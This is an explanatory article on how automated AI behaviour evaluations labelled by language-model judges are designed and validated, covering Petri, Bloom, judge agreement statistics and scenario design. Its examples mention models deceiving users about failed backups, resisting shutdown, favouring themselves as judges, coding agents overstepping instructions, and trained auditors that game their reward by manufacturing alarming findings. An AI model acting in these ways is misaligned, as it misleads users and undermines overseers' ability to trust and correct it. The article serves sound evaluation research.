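# Validity of automated AI evaluations labelled by language models

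## What is an automated evaluation labelled by a language model, and what would make it valid?

An automated evaluation labelled by a language model is a test in which software puts an AI model into prepared situations, records what it does, and has a second language model label whether a particular behaviour occurred. AI developers run such tests before releasing a model, and outside evaluators run them to compare models from different companies. The behaviours range from refusing a reasonable request to deceiving a user. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of conversations in which the model deceived someone, or a comparison between two rates.

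Governments have begun to write guidance for parts of this practice. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an automated evaluation as one that scores individual items without a person directly judging each one. Its advice deals mostly with what models can do, and it expressly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as how often it deceives.

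### From a scenario to a claim

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, A and B, and wants to know whether B deceives users less often than A does. The developer first writes a *scenario*, the situation in which a test begins. In this scenario, the model manages the nightly backups of a small business. The developer has rigged the backup tool to fail and return an error message that the model can read. A little later, the owner of the business, played by another language model, asks whether last night's backup went through.

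The model under test is the *target*. A *configuration* is the target plus its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), tools, surrounding software, sampling settings (which control how random its output is) and reasoning budget (which limits how much it may work through before answering). An evaluation compares configurations, so if model A had a larger reasoning budget than model B, the budget might account for any difference between their results. In a worked example, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings of a hacking test: a cap of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, a command line, a Python interpreter and a system prompt. It also notes that nobody had explicitly told the models they were under evaluation.

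A *scripted run* is one automated interaction between the target and a scenario. The script need not fix every line, and the simulated owner may improvise. Each run produces a transcript of the messages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the target's written reasoning. Because a model can respond differently each time, even with the sampling randomness set to zero, the developer runs each of 50 scenarios about failed tasks 20 times, producing 1,000 transcripts per version.

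Each transcript then goes to the *judge*, which is a language model together with its prompt and settings. Changing the prompt makes it a different judge, even if the model stays the same. Here the judge answers yes or no, using the definition of deception in its prompt, and that answer is the *automated label*. The judge labels 310 of A's 1,000 transcripts as deceptive and 240 of B's 1,000, which gives rates of 0.31 and 0.24. The developer concludes that B deceives users less, although nobody has yet read more than a handful of the transcripts.

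### Why a model does the labelling

Many tests don't need a judge, because a few lines of code can check a multiple-choice answer or the hidden password in a hacking exercise. But deception has no fixed wording that code could search for, and neither do simpler behaviours such as refusal. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues first searched for phrases such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which a model had refused its task. This turned up a few cases, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that models also refused in other words, and differently from one generation to the next. They wrote a judge prompt with four categories of refusal instead.

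Length is another reason. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools in a loop, may take thousands of actions and produce millions of tokens of reasoning in one task. The number of transcripts is a further reason. Anthropic tried out Petri, its open-source tool for generating and scoring such conversations, on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Even one run per pairing gives 1,554 transcripts. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 260 hours, and the next release would require another round of reading.

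Using one judge throughout also means that every model has the same grader. But the International Network warns that the decision to automate pushes evaluators towards studying concepts that a machine can easily score, at the expense of the ones they cared about. It advises treating that decision as a separate design step.

### What the evaluation is meant to estimate

The *estimand* is the quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate. "How often the model deceives users" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which users, which tasks or what counts as deceiving. In the backup example, a usable estimand would be the share of conversations in which the target tells the user that a task succeeded when its tools have shown that it failed, across all situations in which a tool fails and the user asks about it. Suppose the true values, which the developer does not know, are 0.30 for A and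 0.20 for B.

This wording is still ambiguous, because a single score can stand for two quantities. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. For the developer, the first is the deception rate on these 50 scenarios, and the second is the rate across all the failed-task situations of which the 50 are a sample. Most readers take an evaluation to be about the second, which is more uncertain because another 50 scenarios might have given a different rate. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence for a general difference stays weak.

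### Checking the judge against people

To check how far the labels can be trusted, the developer randomly selects 100 of A's transcripts and 100 of B's and has human raters read and label them under a stated procedure. The label the raters reach for a transcript is its *human reference label*. The 200 transcripts, which now have both human and automated labels, form the *calibration set*. The counts in this example are invented and neater than real ones would be.

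| | Judge: deceptive | Judge: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: deceptive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Humans: not deceptive | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly deceptive transcripts that the judge labels as deceptive, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. *Specificity* is the share of transcripts truly free of deception that the judge labels that way, here 135 of 150, or 0.90. *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical diagnostic testing, adds the two and subtracts one:

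J = 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. It is also 0 for a judge that clears every transcript, because that judge has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A negative J means that the judge flags a larger share of the transcripts it should clear than of those it should flag.

The judge that clears every transcript would still match the human raters on 150 of the 200, an accuracy of 75%, without finding a single deceptive one. Its accuracy would be even higher if deception were rarer. Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that really are deceptive, also depends on the mix. In the table it is 40 of 55, or about 73%. If only 10 of the 200 transcripts were deceptive, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 of them along with 19 honest ones, and precision would fall to about 30%. Sensitivity and specificity do not change when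 only the mix does, so *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J or a rescaled version of it. J is also useful for comparing models. If the judge errs at the same rates on both versions, the gap between their labelled rates is J times the true gap. Here that is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, the difference between 0.31 and 0.24.

In these definitions, "truly" means "according to the human raters", so a sensitivity of 0.80 is relative to particular people following particular instructions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explicitly treat human judgement as the ground truth and assume that raters either agree or settle their differences by a protocol fixed in advance. This assumption is safer for some behaviours than for others. One careful reader can establish whether a tool call failed, but for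 something like harmfulness or tone, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues ask for several raters, ideally ones who have not seen the judge's labels and do not know what result the researcher hopes for. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, are more sceptical. They point to two decades of human ratings of machine-written text in which researchers defined their criteria inconsistently, if at all, and gave raters vague instructions.

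### A judge that is consistent and wrong

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *Validity* is how far the measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. Chehbouni and colleagues use an account from social science in which random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly reliable but does not measure the temperature.

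In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) reports an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them had instructions naming the wrong destination. In some teams the agents could read each other's output, and in others they could not. The judge received a list of true facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. The measured hallucination rate was 0.289 when agents could not read each other's output and 0.554 when they could, which looked like an error spreading through the team.

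When an agent wrote, in effect, "my colleague's booking says Lisbon and the task says Barcelona", the judge counted a hallucination, even though the agent had mentioned the wrong city in order to correct it. Rodrigues then had three judges from three companies relabel the outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. When only assertions counted, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. When any mention of a wrong value counted, the same judges reproduced most of the original effect, a rise of 0.20. Repeating the measurement or switching to another vendor's model would therefore not have exposed the fault, which was in the question put to the judge. No human has yet checked the new labels, so the corrected figure is provisional. Still, it is clear from the judge's instructions that they did not separate mentioning a wrong value from asserting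 one. This distorted the comparison because agents that can read each other's mistakes have far more occasion to report them.

### Three inferences

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of how someone interprets a score, rather than of the judge, and holds that broader interpretations need more evidence. The developer's labels might well support the statement that A's transcripts contain more deception than B's. The claim that B will deceive the developer's customers less often is much broader, and it requires three inferences to hold at once.

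The scenarios must represent the situations of interest. If real owners seldom ask about backups, or if most real deception concerns prices, then 50 well-made scenarios about failed tasks estimate the wrong thing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists representative inputs and a sample large enough to tell a difference from noise among the minimum requirements for any inference from a test to deployment. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests model behaviour under pressure, had 100 participants rate how realistic its scenarios were, with five people rating each one. Such ratings can weed out absurd scenarios, but they cannot establish how common the remaining situations are, because a realistic situation may still be rare.

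The run must also resemble real use. Even when a scenario describes a common problem, the run can be unrealistic because the simulated owner is more patient than a real one, or because something in the conversation reveals to the target that it is being tested. The International Network treats such cues as a matter of external validity, which is whether test results carry over to the real world, and notes that a model may be aware that it is being tested without writing that it is.

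Finally, the label must match the concept. Chen and colleagues propose that the label should stay the same when an edit is irrelevant to the concept and change when the edit is relevant. Suppose the target admits in a transcript that the backup failed. Rewriting the admission in a stiffer tone should not affect the label, but changing "failed" to "finished" should flip it. Most checks on judges have tested irrelevant changes like the first edit, and a judge can pass all of those checks while missing changes that matter.

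*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) similarly divides an evaluation into generating tasks, simulating users and judging, and suggests that losses compound across these stages. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole evaluation keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers this calculation as a heuristic, and it should stay one, because an evaluator can't measure the percentage of valid signal from a transcript. Whatever the exact percentages, excellent labels can't make up for badly chosen scenarios.

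Comparisons are somewhat less sensitive to error than rates. If a scenario exaggerates deception equally in A and B, their ranking may still be correct even though both rates are too high. But in the travel-planning teams, the error was mostly on one side.

### Two kinds of human observation

Proposals to check automated labels against "human observation" can mean that people label the same transcripts as the judge, as the raters of the calibration set did. They can also mean that people record what happens in real use, for instance when business owners report that an assistant misled them about a backup. Labelling the same transcripts tests whether the labels match the concept. It cannot reveal that the scenarios were unrepresentative or the simulated owner unrealistic, because the human raters read the same artificial conversations as the judge. Observing real use can help reveal both problems,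 though the people recording it may miss things that a reader of the transcript would catch.

A pilot programme by NIST (2025) collected both users' answers and annotators' labels on the same conversations. In its field tests, people used chat applications for everyday purposes, such as finding out about a television series without learning the ending, and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators labelled the dialogues. For the television application, users' answers on whether it had revealed spoilers gave a risk score of 0.0 out of 10, while annotators' answers on whether it had broken its rules gave 3.26. The two questions overlap only in part, because withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules, but someone who has not seen a series would also find it hard to recognise a spoiler.

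## How are scripted runs designed so that comparisons can be repeated?

The developer who compared versions A and B on failed backups will want to give version C the same test. This is hard because a language model plays the business owner and will not write the same messages twice. The developer has to choose which parts of the test to fix in advance and which to leave to a model at run time. Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, the latter released in late 2025, make this choice differently. Petri searches for many kinds of concerning behaviour, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs.

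### Bloom: from a description to a rate

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a *seed*, a configuration file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the model for each stage and settings such as the maximum number of turns. It then runs in four stages.

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it comes about. The later stages receive this account as context.
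2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt for the target and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model conducts the conversations. It plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the target calls, and it stops when it reaches the turn limit or has drawn out the behaviour.
4. Judgment: the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour. It also scores secondary qualities, such as how unrealistic the conversation was. A further model then writes a report on the whole set.

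Bloom's main measure is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs that score at least 7. This cut-off reduces each graded score to something like the yes-or-no label in the backup example, which loses information. Five runs scoring 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6 have the same elicitation rate, 0.6, as five runs scoring 10, 10, 10, 1 and 1. Bloom can also report the average score.

Gupta and colleagues used the tool to test 16 models for four behaviours, including resisting shutdown and favouring themselves when acting as judges. They generated three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in all, and report that designing and generating the four tests took only a few days. The tool generates each test from a seed, but using the same seed twice can produce different scenarios as well as different conversations, so they ask users to publish the seed with any result.

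### Petri: an auditor, a target and a judge

In Petri, a "seed instruction" describes a single scenario, usually in one paragraph. A model called the *auditor* turns it into a conversation with the target. In the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed instruction tells the auditor to play someone near the start of a manic episode and find out whether the target will support the person's destructive plans.

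The auditor first writes a system prompt for the target, sets up any simulated tools and sends an opening message. In the example, the user wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. After each response, the auditor prepares the next message or tool result. It can also *roll back* the conversation to an earlier point. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can return to the start, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a record of the discarded branch.

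When the conversation ends, the judge reads every branch and gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 dimensions, citing specific messages as evidence. A few dimensions are about the quality of the test itself, such as whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario or the conversation kept repeating itself.

For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published that January, the researchers added 70 scenarios to the original 111. They ran every target through all 181 scenarios twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then scored every transcript. For each target, this gives:

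181 scenarios × 2 auditors = 362 transcripts

362 transcripts × 3 judges = 1,086 scores on each dimension

The same two auditors test every target and the same three judges score the conversations, so no result depends on the habits of one model. The 1,086 scores are not all independent, because all three judges score each conversation. Each auditor ran each scenario only once, so a difference between the two auditors on a scenario could come from how they test or from chance.

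Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that no AI developer controls a tool that outsiders use to compare developers' models. Meridian Labs now maintains Petri with a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The latest release in Meridian Labs' change log is Petri 3.0.9. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version of Bloom built on Petri. That version saves the generated scenarios as text files that a researcher can read, edit and reuse on other targets.

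### Fixed prompts and adaptive auditors

The simplest way to give two models the same test is to send both the same words, so that any difference between their responses cannot come from the question. Bloom supports this for single-turn conversations, where the user asks and the target answers. Longer conversations are harder to script in advance, because a prewritten second message may make no sense after an unexpected first response. A developer who sends only fixed prompts learns how models react to those particular wordings.

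Fixed prompts also become less reliable over time, because test items, answers or close variants can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists this problem, called *contamination*, among the hazards that can distort a score. The risk is greatest for tests that are public or reused often, so OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. In the backup example, a later version might have learned to admit failure in those 50 scenarios while deceiving as often as before in others, so the developer would measure an improvement that customers would not experience. Generating fresh scenarios helps, though Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's own output could end up in training data too.

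An adaptive auditor can follow up on a vague answer or find a framing that nobody thought to write down, but it gives each target a different test. Suppose one target immediately agrees to plan the trip to Nevada, while another refuses and the auditor tries again with the softer request. The more cautious target has then faced two attempts instead of one, and the judge's score covers both. With rollback on, Petri comes closer to measuring whether an auditor can obtain the behaviour within a set number of turns than how often an ordinary user would meet it. Bloom has a milder form of the same problem, because the conversation may continue until the behaviour appears. By default, Petri allows 30 turns and rollback, while Petri Bloom allows 15 turns and no rollback, which reflects the tools' different purposes.

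Auditors also differ in how well they test, so an alarming transcript may result as much from the auditor's behaviour as from the target's. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors by rewarding them for successful investigations. When the reward was a score for how concerning the target's behaviour looked, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. When the reward was for identifying a behaviour that the researchers had planted in the target, the auditor's questioning became aggressive and manipulative. The best auditor learned from comparisons between pairs of investigations and also practised on targets with nothing to find. It varied its framings systematically and rarely raised false alarms.

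A developer can also take a middle course, which is to fix the scenarios and let the conversations vary.

| What is the same for every target | What varies | What a difference between targets may reflect, besides chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every word of the prompt | The response | The targets' behaviour on that wording, or training on the test |
| The scenario, auditor and settings | The conversation | The targets' behaviour, or how the auditor adapted to each |
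| The description of the behaviour | The scenario and the conversation | All of these, plus the difficulty of the scenarios |

Many evaluators will want more than one of these. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks alongside adversarial auditing, in which the auditor looks for failures. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest using Petri to find a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

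### Running every configuration on the same scenarios

Scenarios differ greatly in how strongly they tempt a model to deceive, and this can swamp the difference between two models. Suppose there are only two kinds of failed backup, and both are equally common. In one, the owner is rushing to a meeting and wants a quick yes. In the other, the owner has time to listen. Leaving the judge's errors aside, the true deception rates are:

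| | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed owner | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Patient owner | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If the developer tested A only with rushed owners and B only with patient ones, the gap would appear to be 0.48. If the owners were swapped, A would have a rate of 0.10 and B a rate of 0.38, and the developer would pick the wrong version. When both versions face both owners, the gap is 0.12 with rushed owners and 0.08 with patient ones, which averages to the true gap of 0.10.

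The reason is simple algebra. Let a and b be the overall rates of A and B. Let d stand for how much a scenario raises or lowers deception in both models, and let u and v stand for any further effect it has on A alone and on B alone. Then in that scenario:

A's rate = a + d + u

B's rate = b + d + v

A's rate − B's rate = (a − b) + (u − v)

The shared difficulty, d, cancels out. With the rushed owner, d is 0.19, nearly twice the gap the developer wants to measure, while u and v are only 0.01 and −0.01.

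Using 50 scenarios reduces the effect of which scenarios happen to be drawn, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each model's deception rate varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 0.20. If A and B each get their own random set of 50, differences between the sets will typically shift the measured gap by about 0.04. If they share one set, and their rates across scenarios have a correlation of 0.8, the typical shift is about 0.018. Adding scenarios would shrink both figures, but running each scenario more often would not, because repeats reduce only the randomness of individual conversations.

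Sharing scenarios does not remove u and v, and with an adaptive auditor these include whatever the auditor did differently for each target. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports running Petri 2.0 on identical scenarios, ten times for each combination of models, to compare ordinary models with versions stripped of their refusals and larger models with smaller ones. On Petri's "concerning" dimension, most of the variation in scores came from the choice of target and little from the auditor or the judge. Ten repeats were enough to bring chance variation below the difference between the models. However, a model without refusals is easy to tell from an ordinary one. Two successive releases from the same company may differ much less, and a modest auditor effect could then be as large as the difference between them.

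Failed runs can also undo the pairing. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises first checking the scores for auditor failure and repetitive loops, then dropping or repeating the runs where the test itself went wrong. If the developer drops a difficult scenario for A but keeps it for B, its difficulty no longer cancels out in the comparison. It is safer to repeat the failed run or drop that scenario for both.

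### How stable are Bloom's results?

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on pairs of models where they knew which should score higher, because for most behaviours nobody knows a model's true rate. They wrote ten system prompts, each instructing a Claude model to show a particular quirk, such as flattering the user, defending the dignity of inanimate objects or growing peppier as the conversation went on. They compared 50 runs of each quirky model with 50 runs of the same model without the prompt, and repeated the comparison three times. The models that conducted and judged the conversations could not see the prompt.

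Bloom separated the quirky model from its baseline for nine of the ten quirks, whether or not the seed included example transcripts. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the baseline model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one, so there was hardly any gap to detect. But direct instructions to behave oddly tend to have large effects, and a test that detects them may still miss the difference between rates of 0.30 and 0.20. Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with their own on 40 transcripts, but this doesn't test whether the runs are stable.

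The researchers then ran each of 50 scenarios five times to see how much results vary by chance. Scenarios with very high or low average scores gave nearly the same result each time, while those with middling averages varied widely. The researchers found the same pattern when they made small changes to ten scenarios instead of repeating them exactly.

Some of this pattern comes from the scale itself. Scores can't vary much when their average is close to 1 or 10, because nearly every run must have scored close to that limit. The pattern still affects comparisons, because the scenarios with middling scores are often the ones that can reveal a difference between A and B, and a single run is least reliable in those scenarios. A scenario in which both always deceive, or both never do, adds nothing to the measured gap between them.

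The largest shifts came from changing the rollout model, which conducts the conversation. The researchers generated scenarios for three of the quirks once, gave the same scenarios to four different rollout models and kept Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. For the quirk of growing peppier, the quirky model and its baseline scored about six points apart on the ten-point scale with most rollout models, but about one point apart with GPT-5. Since the scenarios and the judge were the same, the rollout model is the likely cause. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two models hardly differed.

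Gupta and colleagues still had the impression that GPT-5 was the best at simulating complex technical environments, whereas Opus 4.1 was better at drawing out behaviour in conversation. The content of the scenarios also depends on which model writes them. When they asked several models to write questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others.

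Such changes can alter the order of the targets as well as their scores. The researchers checked this for four Claude models on a test of self-preference, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when they show no agreement. W was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts and 0.63 across different conversation lengths. It was only 0.38 across different levels of reasoning effort for the models running the evaluation, which is hard to distinguish from chance with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every case, but the other three changed places.

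The auditor's background information may also matter, though the evidence is less clear. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes giving a Petri auditor an external codebase or transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. Neither had an effect that generalised. The paper presents this as a sign of how sensitive automated audits are to experimental conditions.

### What to hold fixed and record

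OpenAI recommends in its playbook that a controlled comparison between systems keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either the same surrounding software or a set of standard versions chosen in advance. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in one set of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The playbook leaves open how to test for tendencies such as deception, but the budget can affect those results too. Gupta and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more reasoning effort could reduce its bias towards itself.

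Someone who wants to repeat the test next year needs a record of at least the following:

- the target's full configuration, including the exact model identifier, and the date of the run
- the scenario files themselves, together with the seed and the model that generated them
- the auditor's model, instructions and settings, including the turn limit, rollback and any filter for unrealistic messages
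- the judge's model, settings and full scoring instructions, and the cut-off for counting a behaviour as present
- the number of repeats and the rule for combining them
- the version of the evaluation software
- the complete transcripts, including failed runs

Some of these seemingly clerical details can change the result. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* explains that Petri averages the scores of repeated runs by default, but that users can choose the maximum instead. Suppose the developer runs each scenario five times and counts it as deceptive if any run is. If each model's rate were the same in every scenario, A's would rise from 0.30 to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, and B's from 0.20 to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. The gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.16 without any change in either model.

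Software updates can have similar effects. According to Meridian Labs' change log, version 3.0.9 of Petri changed how the judge handles branching conversations. Since version 3.0.6, a transcript that the judge refuses to score has been left unscored, whereas previously the refusal would have crashed the run. If the judge refuses to score one target's worst transcripts more often, that target's average will look better than it should.

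Even a complete record of a run does not guarantee the same output when the run is repeated. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, distinguishes *re-scoring*, which applies a scoring rule to stored responses, from *re-generation*, which repeats the set-up to produce new responses that may differ from the originals. A company that hosts a model may also change it without changing its name, so the audit recorded the time of each run as well as the model's identifier.

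With stored transcripts, the developer can still compare version A with version C if the company withdraws A before C is ready. The developer can no longer run A on new scenarios, but can run C on the old ones and have one judge label both sets of transcripts. Re-scoring keeps the conversations constant, but it is less exact with a language model than with a fixed rule, because some judges give the same transcript different scores on different occasions.

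When a test has to change, the cleanest remedy is to rerun the earlier models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new software. Meridian Labs similarly advises rescoring every side of a comparison if the wording of the scoring instructions changes partway through.

### Why the scores are relative

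Anthropic's researchers caution that Petri's scores are "primarily meaningful in relative (rather than absolute) terms". A target's average score depends on how many scenarios give it a chance to show the behaviour, a number they describe as largely arbitrary.

Suppose that 20 of Petri's 181 scenarios offered an opening for deception, and that A took it 30% of the time and B 20%. Their deception rates over the whole set would be 3.3% and 2.2%. If the researchers had happened to write 40 such scenarios out of 181, the rates would be 6.6% and 4.4%. A business owner couldn't use either pair of rates to predict how often the assistant will mislead them.

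Meridian Labs advises users to compare the differences between scores, on the grounds that a judge is reasonably consistent when it applies the same instructions. But the size of a difference also depends on the mix of scenarios. Here the difference doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points, while A's rate stays at one and a half times B's. The ranking is less sensitive to the mix, but it can also change. If A deceives more about failed tasks and B deceives more about prices, adding enough scenarios about prices will give B the higher overall rate.

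## How well do automated labels agree with human labels, and what does agreement show?

The developer in the backup example has 200 transcripts labelled by both the judge and human raters. The simplest way to compare the two sets of labels is *percentage agreement*, the share of transcripts on which they match. Here they match on 175 of the 200 transcripts (40 labelled deceptive and 135 labelled honest), or 87.5%.

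### Correcting for chance

Some of those matches would have occurred even if the judge had ignored the transcripts. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each rater kept using "deceptive" as often as now, but at random. The humans call 25% of the transcripts deceptive and the judge calls 27.5% deceptive, so chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.275 + 0.75 × 0.725, or 0.6125. That gives:

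κ = (0.875 − 0.6125) / (1 − 0.6125) = 0.68

Kappa is 1 when the labels always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose human raters label 50 of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive, and a judge model labels none as deceptive. The judge agrees with the raters on 950 transcripts, or 95%. The agreement expected by chance is also 95% (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1), so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero.

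The developer's judge would have a lower percentage agreement than this. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, it would find 40 of the 50 deceptive transcripts but wrongly flag 95 honest ones.

| Judge | Transcripts that are deceptive | Agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's judge | 25% | 87.5% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Developer's judge | 5% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
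| Always answers no | 5% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

Kappa is zero for the judge that always answers no, but it also falls from 0.68 to 0.39 for the developer's judge when only the frequency of the behaviour changes. Kappas from two samples are therefore hard to compare if the behaviour was more common in one of them.

Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK and AC1 have a serious drawback for rare behaviours because both stay high when one label dominates. The judge that always answers no would score 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is more informative.

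A low kappa can also reveal a real failure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their instructions, for example by installing software the task does not require. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared their majority vote with the labels of several model judges. On unnecessary changes to the computing environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority 98% of the time, but kappa was −0.01.

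According to Do and colleagues, such scores result largely from the rarity of violations. But if both figures describe the same 200 runs, the judge and the human majority disagreed on four runs and never flagged the same one. A single shared flag would have raised kappa to about 0.3. In that case, the humans flagged at most three runs, far too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. To validate a judge for a behaviour this rare, an evaluator has to look for more positive cases instead of labelling another small random sample.

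### Which statistic fits which ratings

Cohen's kappa is designed for two raters who both put every transcript into a category. Many evaluations have more raters, missing ratings or a scale from 1 to 10. *Krippendorff's alpha* (α) covers these cases:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Its advantage is that the analyst can choose how to measure disagreement. On an ordered scale, a 1 against a 10 can count as much worse than a 6 against a 7, whereas ordinary kappa treats both simply as mismatches. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, alpha and kappa are usually close, and both are 0.68 for the backup transcripts. Caban matches statistics to designs roughly as follows:

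| Raters | Categories | Ordered scores |
|---|---|---|
| The same two on every transcript | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Three or more, with the same number per transcript | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Some ratings missing, or the number of raters varies | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and Fleiss' kappa extends chance correction to larger panels.

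*Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the judge's ordering of the transcripts matches the humans' ordering. It suits graded scores when only the order matters. If humans score five transcripts 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 and the judge scores them 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But with Bloom's cut-off of 7, the humans find the behaviour in three of the transcripts and the judge finds it in one.

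*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics comparing its language model judge with human graders. Correlations show whether the judge ranks the answers as the humans do, the average absolute error shows how far its grades are from theirs, and kappa shows whether they agree on who passes. The paper also measures how reliable a single human grader is, since a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other.

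### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judges mostly had to choose the better of two answers, which is a simpler task than finding deception in a long transcript. The researchers used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons on which human experts had given their preferences
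- JudgeBench, with 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled for correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, against a raw agreement of 85%. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

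Chance can explain only part of that gap. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie), and the researchers put chance agreement at about one third. Correcting 0.849 for that gives (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77. The reported kappa is only 0.51, apparently because it includes comparisons that the experts called ties, which the raw figure leaves out. If so, it implies about 67% agreement over all the comparisons. The judges' trouble with ties is a weakness, but 85% agreement does not always correspond to a kappa of about 0.5. On RewardBench, where one answer is always the preferred one, the average gap was only about 10 points.

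The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 19th or 20th on JudgeBench (the paper gives the largest shift as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others). Some of this movement means little, because all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences decided their order. But on JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, with Llama at 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. A judge that predicts which answer people will prefer may be poor at telling which answer is correct, so a developer can't choose a judge to label deception from a general leaderboard.

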